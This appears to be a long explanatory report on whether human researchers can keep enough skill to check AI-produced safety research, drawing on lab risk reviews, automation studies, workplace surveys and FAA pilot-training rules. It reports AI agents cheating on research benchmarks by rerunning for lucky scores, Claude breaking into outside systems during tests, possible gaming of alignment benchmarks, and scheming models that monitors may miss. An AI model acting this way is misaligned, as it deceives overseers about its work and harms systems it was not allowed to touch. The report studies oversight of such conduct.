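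Such assessments can rest on little evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its models had become too capable for the standard tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it.

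Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a longer argument from eight claims about the danger of misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, in which it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Someone has to judge whether these four weaker claims together justify the stronger one. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Anthropic also sought a review from people.

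In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

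They reached these views by reading the internal report, without running any experiments. They accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning, which matters because limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve. Their review shows that people still judge research this way, but not that they do it well, since nobody yet knows whether the reviewers were right. More access does not remove the difficulty. In its later study of research speed at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

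### What a lab can leave to machines

AI can take over more of this judging in some kinds of research than in others. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, a clear metric shows whether something improved. In normal science, people argue about what a result means, but new experiments or mathematical proofs usually settle the argument. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think the question through, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, includes all three. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the parts that experiments can test.

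Mathematics is the field where people can hand over the most checking to machines. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether an AI wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what it is supposed to mean. Nobody has a formal statement of a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users", so a proof checker can't check it.

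Benchmarks cover more of what labs care about. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes work from Anthropic's fellowship program in which AI agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

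The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. But luck does not explain the whole result, because for all ten problems the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

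This is strong evidence that people need not personally judge every piece of safety research. But people still had to judge the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each one. They expect the approach to struggle with failures too new to have a benchmark, and do not claim that it extends to research without clear measures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to game them. This kind of automation leaves people fewer judgments to make, but a mistake about one benchmark affects every method the lab scores with it.

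AI can also help check research. Chen and colleagues had one AI monitor read each agent's code before training and another search the agents' records for cheating afterwards. The search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitors may have shared the agents' blind spots because both ran on the same model.

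AI checking is fast, but its accuracy is uneven. Macnamara (2026) discusses a study in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract data from thousands of research papers, a job that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the type of data, so a user would need to know which data to distrust.

A search at Anthropic went wrong in a different way, by leaving out relevant records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI agents to look for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The agents scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about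 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as serious. No team of people could have read that many records, but reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed that others were missing.

### Why reviewers miss AI's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an AI that isn't scheming could produce convincing safety research that is badly wrong. They call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether it was done correctly, as with writing the code for an experiment, and "fuzzy" if they can't, as with deciding what the experiment implies about a future model. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is wrong in consistent ways, so people can't catch the errors or train AI to avoid them.

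They give four reasons why AI's errors on such tasks should be harder to spot than a colleague's. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are ones people overlook. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might never think to check file names. An AI may eventually support a safety claim with an argument that no human can follow. And many AIs with the same training are likely to make the same errors, whereas a lab's human researchers differ more from one another.

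Shared errors can make a large body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a lab initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption, and so provide no more evidence than a single study, it falls only to 33%. A lab that mistook the second case for the first would be far too confident, even if every study reported its own result correctly. To avoid this, a reviewer has to notice the shared assumption, which may not appear in any of the ten write-ups.

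Human research contains plenty of errors too, and science usually corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Experiments and a better theory later led physicists to abandon the idea. But if a lab wrongly decides that a model is safe, it may release the model before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith contrasts such mistakes with those in research aimed at making AI more capable, where a bad idea usually leads to a failed training run and another try.

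A reviewer who can't judge a piece of work directly can sometimes judge how someone produced it. Carlsmith calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused evaluation. A manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. Her review still works if she has good reason to think the employee is honest. She has less basis for trusting an AI. A lab can test an AI researcher on problems with known answers, but it then has to assume that the AI does equally well on problems where nobody knows the answer.

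This weakens the case for practice somewhat, because evaluating the process takes different skills. A lab would need people who understand how models behave outside their training, and those people might learn little from repeating old experiments by hand.

### Whether a skilled person improves on the AI

Adding a person to a capable AI can make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

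When people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team had people do different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
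| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

Both sides of the dispute can use these findings. If AI already judges research better than people do, giving a human the final say may make the judgments worse. But if people are still better, letting their skill fade could mean that their involvement stops improving the judgments and starts making them worse. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because they compared different tasks rather than the same people before and after losing a skill.

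The experiments also counted every wrong decision equally, which a lab should not do when deciding whether a model is safe. Suppose an AI approves 100 experiments, of which 95 are sound. A human reviewer rejects three of the five flawed ones, but also ten of the sound ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 88%, so by Vaccaro and colleagues' method her review made the result worse. Leaving aside the time she spends, her review is still worthwhile if accepting a flawed experiment does more than 3.3 times as much damage as rejecting a sound one, and in safety research the ratio could be far higher.

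Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

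Understanding the problem mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the advantage of expertise came from being intermediate rather than a novice, and being an expert added little. A lab might conclude that its researchers need to understand experiments well but don't need to be fluent in code, and that they can lose some skill without much harm.

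The study shows that knowledge helps people get results from an agent, but not that it helps them catch hidden mistakes. A session counted as a success if the tests passed and the user was happy, even if the result contained an undetected error. The ratings of expertise and success are also partly linked, because Claude made both and treated being corrected by the user as one sign of expertise.

### A flawed experiment

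An invented example shows what it might take to catch such a mistake. A lab asks an AI agent to make a model more honest. The model currently gives honest answers to 60% of a large pool of questions. The agent tries 150 training methods and tests each on 200 questions drawn at random from the pool. It then writes up the best one, which scored 69%. The agent correctly notes that a useless method would score that high only about once in 200 tries, and adds that the new model passed a check of its general abilities.

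A researcher who hasn't run an experiment for two years might well approve this, because the code works, the arithmetic is right and the write-up is clear. A researcher who still runs experiments regularly would ask how many methods the agent had tried. With 150 attempts, at least one useless method would more likely than not reach 69% by chance. She would have the winning method tested on 1,000 new questions. A useless method would score between 57% and 63% about 19 times in 20, so another score near 69% would show that the improvement was real.

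She would also ask how large a loss of ability the check could miss. Chen and colleagues used a similar check and found that it let through any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. On all ten problems, their agents' best methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, and on five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance. But if the methods had no effect on this ability, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or somewhat likelier because some of the problems shared a starting model. Chen and colleagues say plainly that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged, and a summary that said only "passed" would omit this.

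Statistics courses cover the danger of picking the best of many noisy results, so a researcher who is out of practice would probably recognize the problem if someone pointed it out. But she might have lost the habit of checking for it herself. People tend to form that habit after a promising result of their own disappears when they repeat the experiment. This is a plausible account of how practice helps, but no trial has tested it on AI researchers.

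A lab could also stop relying on the habit. It could require every write-up to state the number of attempts, and use a program to check that number against the logs. Once somebody has identified a type of error, a lab can often automate the check for it. People are then needed mainly to find types of error that nobody has identified yet, and a lab cannot know how many there are.

### Practice for checking

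Even if checking research takes skill, doing the old work may not maintain that skill. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who wrote code without AI later did better at debugging, so doing the work can help with finding errors. But the trial involved only an hour of learning a new tool. The coding-agent study suggests that knowing the subject matters more than being a programmer. Running experiments by hand also teaches a person mostly about the mistakes people make. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that AI makes unfamiliar mistakes, a reviewer who has practiced only on her own work will often look in the wrong places.

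The errors planted in practice exercises should therefore include ones the lab's own models have made. Bowkis and colleagues propose a study in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI's help. They want to learn which errors escape review, but the exercise would also train the reviewers.

Even though people will have AI's help in real reviews, they have reason to practice without it. A reviewer who first asks a model what is wrong with an experiment may adopt the model's blind spots, which may be the same ones that produced the error. She needs to be able to form her own view before she sees the model's answer. Practicing that skill takes much less of the week than doing whole research projects by hand.

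The harder problem, which Bainbridge identified, is that a researcher could stay in perfect practice and still be unable to judge what AI produces. Bowkis and colleagues think choosing and training reviewers carefully would help but probably not be enough, because human judgment has limits. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking a crowd of untrained online workers to evaluate new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. He thinks breaking the task into small pieces and having AIs debate it would probably not help the workers much, and that human experts could be in the same position with research far beyond their own. He is more hopeful about AI that works at the level of the best human researchers, since its work should be about as hard to judge as theirs.

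Practice is therefore most useful while an expert can still judge AI's research but someone who has lost the skill cannot. That period could be short. As a rough illustration, suppose practice keeps researchers one and a half times as good at judging research as they would otherwise be. If the difficulty of judging AI's research doubled every three months, as AI's efficiency at choosing experiments recently has, practice would let researchers keep up for less than two extra months. If it doubled every 14.6 months, as the quality of AI's final results has, they would gain about eight and a half months. Nobody has measured this difficulty on the same scale as researchers' skill, so the real gain could be well outside this range.

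A lab could extend the period in which people can check AI research by having the AI work in ways they can follow, as Bainbridge suggested for automated plants. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that reviewers have less to check and there are fewer hidden connections between results. Reviewers could also refuse to approve anything they don't understand, but only if they can tell when they haven't understood something. This is difficult when a write-up is clear and confident and the reviewer has lost the habit of asking how many methods the agent tried.

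## What researchers and employers say they are losing

Some lab staff who check AI's work say their skills are fading. The fullest account comes from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code. It published the results that December.

### How Anthropic's staff worked in 2025

Staff said that, on average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Company records show that daily code changes per engineer rose 67% after it adopted Claude Code, though this count doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes. If Claude did raise output by 50%, a researcher who spent 5% of her hours on real work without it would lose only 1.7% of her output.

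Most people supervised Claude closely, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves. But between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use, and the average session's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

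Some of those interviewed said they now learned less as they worked. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug herself reads a lot of unrelated code and gradually learns how the whole system works. If Claude finds the bug for her, she skips that reading. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now had to ask AI. Like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, this person had failed to learn a new tool.

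Using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the same coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One person worried less about being unable to do a task alone than about being unable to use AI safely for it. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a talented beginner, and that only an experienced person would have recognized the problem.

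Some engineers therefore practice without AI. One occasionally solves a problem by hand despite knowing that Claude could solve it. Anthropic does not say how many people do this or how often, and it mentions no rule requiring it.

### Staff who were not worried

One engineer agreed that their skills were fading, but said they no longer needed those skills and could regain them if that changed. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third said that working with Claude still meant thinking problems through, and had made learning faster. The engineer who dismissed talk of getting rusty expected that coding would never go back to the way it was.

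The first of these answers works well for fallback skill. If Claude stops working, everyone knows at once, and an experienced engineer can start relearning. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives this some support, since the experienced doctors did about as well after losing their AI tool as before they had it. But a reviewer gets no such signal when she needs her checking skills. If she has stopped asking how many methods an agent tried, she will approve the write-up without asking.

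The prediction about coding is probably right, but it covers only writing code, and someone who never programs for a living again may still need to recognize a bad experiment.

Even people who felt safe themselves saw a problem for beginners. One senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew the right answer, thanks to years of programming the hard way, and would worry more if they were just starting their career. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, though Claude answered those questions better and helped the colleagues learn faster.

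### How well the survey has aged

Just over half of the respondents answered open invitations in Anthropic's internal chat. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. The company then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product, and engineers may have hesitated to admit that they no longer understood their own code.

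The change in models since the survey matters even more than the survey's flaws. Anthropic's best models in August 2025 were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On the trend line from Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best models then chose experiments about a fifth as efficiently as a top expert. About a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as a top expert. Staff who still made such choices themselves in 2025 may have handed many of them to models since, so the survey probably overstates how much unassisted work they still do.

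Anthropic said it expected to share "more concrete plans" in 2026. It was discussing the findings with staff and managers, and considering guidance on working with AI and ways to retrain people for new roles. It is unclear whether those plans appeared. The company's later research includes the Trio trial and a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, but both examine how programmers use AI and don't set out what Anthropic's staff should do.

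### A warning from inside the lab

In November 2026, Addy Osmani, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, posted an essay on X about thinking critically while agents do the work. He wrote that little in his working day still forced him to think critically, and that unused skills would disappear "probably faster than you might guess", according to TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*.

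Osmani strongly favors working with agents and often runs several at once. But he finds that people become less alert as obvious errors become rarer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026). Someone may read an agent's first report carefully, skim the second and check only the outline of the third. Bainbridge said much the same about reliable machinery in 1983.

Osmani worries most about "cognitive surrender", a term from the Wharton School researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. In *Cognitive Surrender*, he contrasts it with using a calculator, where the user still judges whether the answer is sensible. A person who has surrendered never forms her own answer, so she has nothing to compare with the AI's.

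His remedy is to form a hypothesis before consulting the AI, then look for evidence that would overturn its conclusion. This takes much less time than doing the whole task by hand. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, also suggests that new programmers predict what might fail and occasionally work through a problem manually. He argues that people learn little from finishing a task if nothing went wrong, which fits Shen and Tamkin's idea that programmers learned by fixing their own errors. We can't tell from one engineer's account how common the problem is at Anthropic, but at least one person there still thought it unsolved a year after the staff study.

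### Executives who see skills eroding

Employers outside the labs report similar worries. For *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Half said they were already seeing deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a serious threat within three to five years. Almost 90% cited people relying on AI's output without challenging it, and 53% cited junior staff developing more slowly. The executives thought the skills most at risk were also the ones their companies most needed, such as judgment and working out what the problem is.

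Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or any targeted program, and a third had never explicitly discussed the matter. If each executive spoke for a different company, about seven companies had a strategy or program, so at least 28 of the roughly 35 executives who saw deskilling worked at companies with neither. Some companies may have held back because trained staff can leave or the benefits come late, and others because they doubted that anything would work.

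The sample is so small that, even if BCG had picked the companies at random, the true share with a plan could be from about 5% to 19%. Goel and colleagues do not say how they chose the executives. BCG also sells advice on managing staff and AI.

In a survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders by the software company GoTo, 39% felt that relying on AI was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent, according to ITPro's *Are AI tools making us less intelligent?*

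These surveys are good evidence that people are worried and that few employers have acted, but poor evidence that anyone has lost a skill. BCG's executives were judging other people, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether an analyst accepts AI's answer because she is in a hurry or because she can no longer produce her own.

People are also poor judges of their own speed and skill. METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and most of the airline pilots who scored below standard in Gillen's test had said they often flew by hand. People can overestimate or underestimate what they have lost. A programmer who feels slow after six months away from coding may have lost less than she fears and recover within a day. A researcher who can no longer spot a flawed experiment will not notice the flaws she misses, so she may report that her skills are fine.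 Anthropic avoided this problem in the Trio trial by quizzing everyone, but its staff survey included no such test.

### What employers have tried

A few employers have introduced regular work without AI. Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank that holds a monthly session and an American telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly contest. David Martin, who co-wrote the BCG report, suggests taking a week off from AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026).

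Programmers have started their own campaigns. No AI Fridays asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week. No Sloptober (2026) challenged individuals to avoid AI tools throughout October, at home and at work. The table compares what these schemes ask for, assuming 260 working days a year.

| Scheme | What people do without AI | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| American telecommunications company | Build a working prototype in three days, once a year | 1% |
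| Indian bank | Discuss cases, solve design problems and review past work, on the first Friday of each month | Up to 5% |
| Martin's suggestion | Their normal job, for one week a quarter | 8% |
| No Sloptober | Everything, for one month a year | 8% |
| No AI Fridays | Write code, read documentation and think problems through, one day a week | 20% |

None of the employers is an AI lab. The bank's sessions only partly count as unassisted practice, because a case discussion may sharpen an analyst's judgment but will not show whether she can still do the analysis that AI now does for her. The telecommunications company's contest is closer to the work itself, but a year is a long gap between sessions.

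No AI Fridays argues that a team with large gains from AI can easily spare one day a week. If AI quadruples the team's output on the days it is used (k = 4), the team would still produce 3.4 times as much as it would with no AI. But it would produce 15% less than a rival that used AI every day, and a lab in a close race would care more about that comparison. The campaign lists one adopter, the programming project htmx, and its tone is half joking, so the "mandate" at htmx may not bind many people.

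Other employers have changed how people use AI instead of setting aside time without it. Shell's early-career staff must test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis of their own before AI refines it. Goel and colleagues report that these staff now ask better questions and become independent sooner, but give no figures or comparison group. At CNIL, France's data protection authority, managers assess how well employees challenge AI's output, which gives staff a reason to maintain a skill that an employer might otherwise never notice. Goel and colleagues also describe unnamed organizations that put invented facts into training exercises to see how people respond. Of these measures, this is the most similar to the planted errors that might help researchers check experiments.

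*Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников* (Лубнина, 2026) reports that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect its staff from mental decline. These exercises are not unassisted practice, because a programmer who solves puzzles is not practicing debugging.

Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers instead require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. An employee with such a target could miss it if she spent her Fridays working without AI.

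Other employers are rethinking their push for staff to use more AI because of its cost, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). That might make a day without AI easier to propose, and No AI Fridays lists lower token use among its benefits. But an employer trying to save money will cut AI use where it is most expensive, which may not be where its staff most need unassisted practice.

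## How airline pilots came to be required to fly by hand

Most of these employers rely on encouragement or on their own schemes. US airlines did much the same for hand flying until March 2019, the deadline for complying with a federal rule that requires every airline pilot to fly certain maneuvers by hand in a simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, took almost 15 years to bring the rule into force.

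When the FAA issued its alert encouraging hand flying in January 2013, Congress had already ordered it to write new training rules, so Congress was not reacting to airlines ignoring that advice. What airlines did after the alert is still useful evidence of how they behaved while hand flying was voluntary.

### From a committee to an act of Congress

The FAA had been studying how crews work with cockpit automation since at least 1996. Around the same time, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, recommended training pilots to recover from upsets, including those that begin while the autopilot is on. In an upset, an aircraft pitches or rolls far outside its normal range, for example by banking more than 45 degrees.

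The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the published text of the rule, describes what happened next. In May 2004 the FAA set up a committee with the industry to review training, which made its recommendations in April 2005. The FAA did not publish a proposal until January 12, 2009. The proposal would have reorganized the training of pilots, flight attendants and dispatchers, and it included practice in recovering from aircraft upsets.

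One month later, on February 12, a Colgan Air flight crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. The aircraft had slowed almost to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. When the control column shook to warn the crew, the captain pulled it back instead of pushing it forward, and the aircraft stalled. The NTSB found that both pilots had failed to notice their airspeed falling.

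The crash is weak evidence of deskilling. The findings that the FAA cites concern the captain's reaction and the crew's poor monitoring, not whether either pilot had lost a skill by relying on the autopilot. Missing a slowly changing number on a display is also more like failing to oversee AI than failing to do the work by hand.

In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require training in avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets, and extra training for pilots who performed badly. It also told the agency to finish the rule it had proposed in 2009. The FAA published a revised proposal in May 2011, received about 130 comments, and issued the final rule in November 2013. In the announcement, *Pilot Training Rule*, Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, thanked the families of the Colgan victims for their help and said the agency had promised to finish the rule that year.

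As the FAA describes the law, Congress asked for training on stalls and upsets but not for hand flying in ordinary conditions. The FAA added the hand-flying training itself, reasoning that pilots who are used to controlling the aircraft are less likely to get into a stall. A panel of experts set up under the law also recommended more manual practice.

The FAA might have required some of this training without the crash, since it had proposed upset training a month earlier. But it shelved much of that proposal, including the new training for flight attendants and dispatchers. It kept what Congress had specifically ordered and the parts it thought would do most for safety. This suggests the law made a difference, though it doesn't establish what the FAA would have done without it.

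### What pilots have to practice

The rule calls the new exercises "extended envelope training". After their initial training, pilots must repeat them at fixed intervals.

| Exercise | What the pilot practices | Maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | Controlling the aircraft at speeds a little above the stall warning | 24 months |
| Unreliable airspeed | Flying by pitch and engine power when the speed reading fails | 24 months |
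| Departure and arrival | Flying the standard instrument routes by hand | 24 months |
| Upset recovery | Returning to normal flight from an extreme pitch or bank | 24 months |
| Full stall | Recovering with an instructor's guidance | 24 months |
| Bounced landing | Regaining control after the aircraft bounces off the runway | 36 months |

Pilots already had to train for departures and arrivals, but they could let the autopilot fly them.

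The new requirement is small. The FAA estimated that the repeat training would take 30 to 45 minutes in the simulator, plus half an hour of ground instruction. Spread over two years, the simulator time comes to at most 23 minutes a year. For a pilot who flies 700 hours a year, that is about 0.05% of flying time, or a hundredth of the 5% used as an example for AI researchers. The rule adds no hand flying on real flights, though pilots do get other practice, since they usually take off and land by hand and have to pass regular checks.

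The FAA also doesn't require airlines to grade all of the new exercises. It had planned to require grading for recovery from upsets and full stalls, but commenters objected. The agency agreed that a successful upset recovery is hard to define. It also worried that grading full stalls would teach pilots to ignore the early warnings instead of reacting to the first one. Pilots still have to pass a check on reacting to an approaching stall.

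Airlines got five years to comply, largely because many simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately. The FAA had to write a separate rule on upgrading them. Unrealistic simulator training may have contributed to an earlier crash. In November 2001, an American Airlines flight crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the copilot reacted to turbulence from another aircraft with such violent rudder movements that the tail fin broke off. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's training program could have given him an exaggerated idea of such turbulence and taught him to react too aggressively.

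That airline had offered upset training though no rule required it. The training may have contributed to a crash, which is another reason for an AI lab to plant errors that its own models have made.

### What it cost, and what airlines said about the cost

The FAA expected the rule to cost between $274.1 million and $353.7 million, according to World Airline News, and to bring $689 million in benefits, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*.

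Other figures in the rule support that range. The FAA calculated that the total would be $323.1 million if an hour in a simulator cost $550, and $332.4 million if it cost $600. If each $50 adds $9.3 million, the total at the $500 the FAA assumed is $313.8 million, almost exactly the middle of the reported range. The estimate covers the ten years from 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars, and includes parts of the rule unrelated to hand flying, such as extra paperwork.

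The cost of $314 million over ten years averages about $380,000 a year for each of the 83 airlines affected. Large airlines would pay much more and small ones less. The FAA checked 22 small airlines and found that the cost would exceed 1% of annual revenue at only two.

To estimate the benefits, the FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less serious. They killed 601 people. The FAA's $689 million estimate includes the value of avoiding deaths and injuries, much of which goes to passengers, although AVweb describes the sum as a benefit to the industry. Airlines bear part of the harm from a crash through compensation and lost business, but an airline that counted only its own gains could conclude that the training wasn't worth the cost even if the FAA's estimate was right.

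Airlines and their trade associations told the FAA that it had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. Several pointed out that the industry books simulators in four-hour blocks, while the FAA had counted only the time each exercise takes. At $500 an hour, 30 to 45 minutes costs $250 to $375, but a whole block costs $2,000. The FAA replied that airlines had five years to renegotiate their contracts and could probably fit the exercises into existing sessions. It found that the benefits would exceed the costs even if pilots needed an extra day of travel.

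Airlines also objected that flying had become safer, so counting accidents from the 1980s and 1990s exaggerated what the training could achieve. Several wanted the FAA to use only accidents from the previous ten years. When the agency tried this, the estimated benefits rose by about 17%. Southwest argued that no more than four of the accidents behind the proposal involved pilots' actions in flight, and that the NTSB had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of the four. The FAA answered that it had rated the extent to which better training would have helped in each accident.

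The airlines were right that the FAA had underestimated one cost. The FAA lets airlines design custom training programs around their own data, and it had assumed that the proposal would cost little for airlines with such programs. On review, it found that these programs generally did not include the new exercises, and it added the cost to its estimate.

These comments are poor evidence that airlines opposed hand flying because of its cost. They were about the much larger 2011 proposal, and the FAA says the final rule left out the provisions whose cost estimates airlines had called too low, such as those on dispatcher training and operating manuals. Nobody commented on the proposal to have pilots fly departures and arrivals by hand.

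### Advice without a deadline

In January 2013, ten months before the final rule, the FAA issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). An analysis of flight data had found an increase in errors by pilots flying manually. The FAA encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when the workload was low, and to emphasize hand flying in training.

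European regulators gave similar advice in April. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), from the European Aviation Safety Agency, describes how much airlines' policies differed. Some required full automation at all times except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

The best evidence on how US airlines responded comes from an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, whose office reviews the FAA's work. For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), auditors interviewed managers at nine airlines chosen at random from 81, and pilots at eight of those nine.

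Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The written policy appeared consistent with the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Only two airlines analyzed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying in initial simulator training, and one encouraged crews to use full automation even during that training. The FAA had not checked whether airlines were doing more hand flying since its alert, and had not given its inspectors guidance on judging whether pilots got enough practice.

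Because the audit covered only nine airlines, the share of the industry that discouraged hand flying could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The auditors also had no comparable figures from before the alert, so they could not tell whether it had changed anything. The audit does show that some airlines still discouraged hand flying at least a year after the FAA had advised the opposite, and that the FAA would not have known.

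In *RAA Acknowledges Pilot Training Rule Announcement* (2013), the president of the Regional Airline Association said that the rule was catching up with practices already in place at many airlines. That may have been true of parts of the rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the FAA's finding that even the custom training programs generally lacked the new exercises.

In May 2017, the FAA issued more detailed advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*. It suggested that pilots periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and that every training program assess how well they did it. It left the captain to decide whether to fly by hand on each flight. It also advised airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number.

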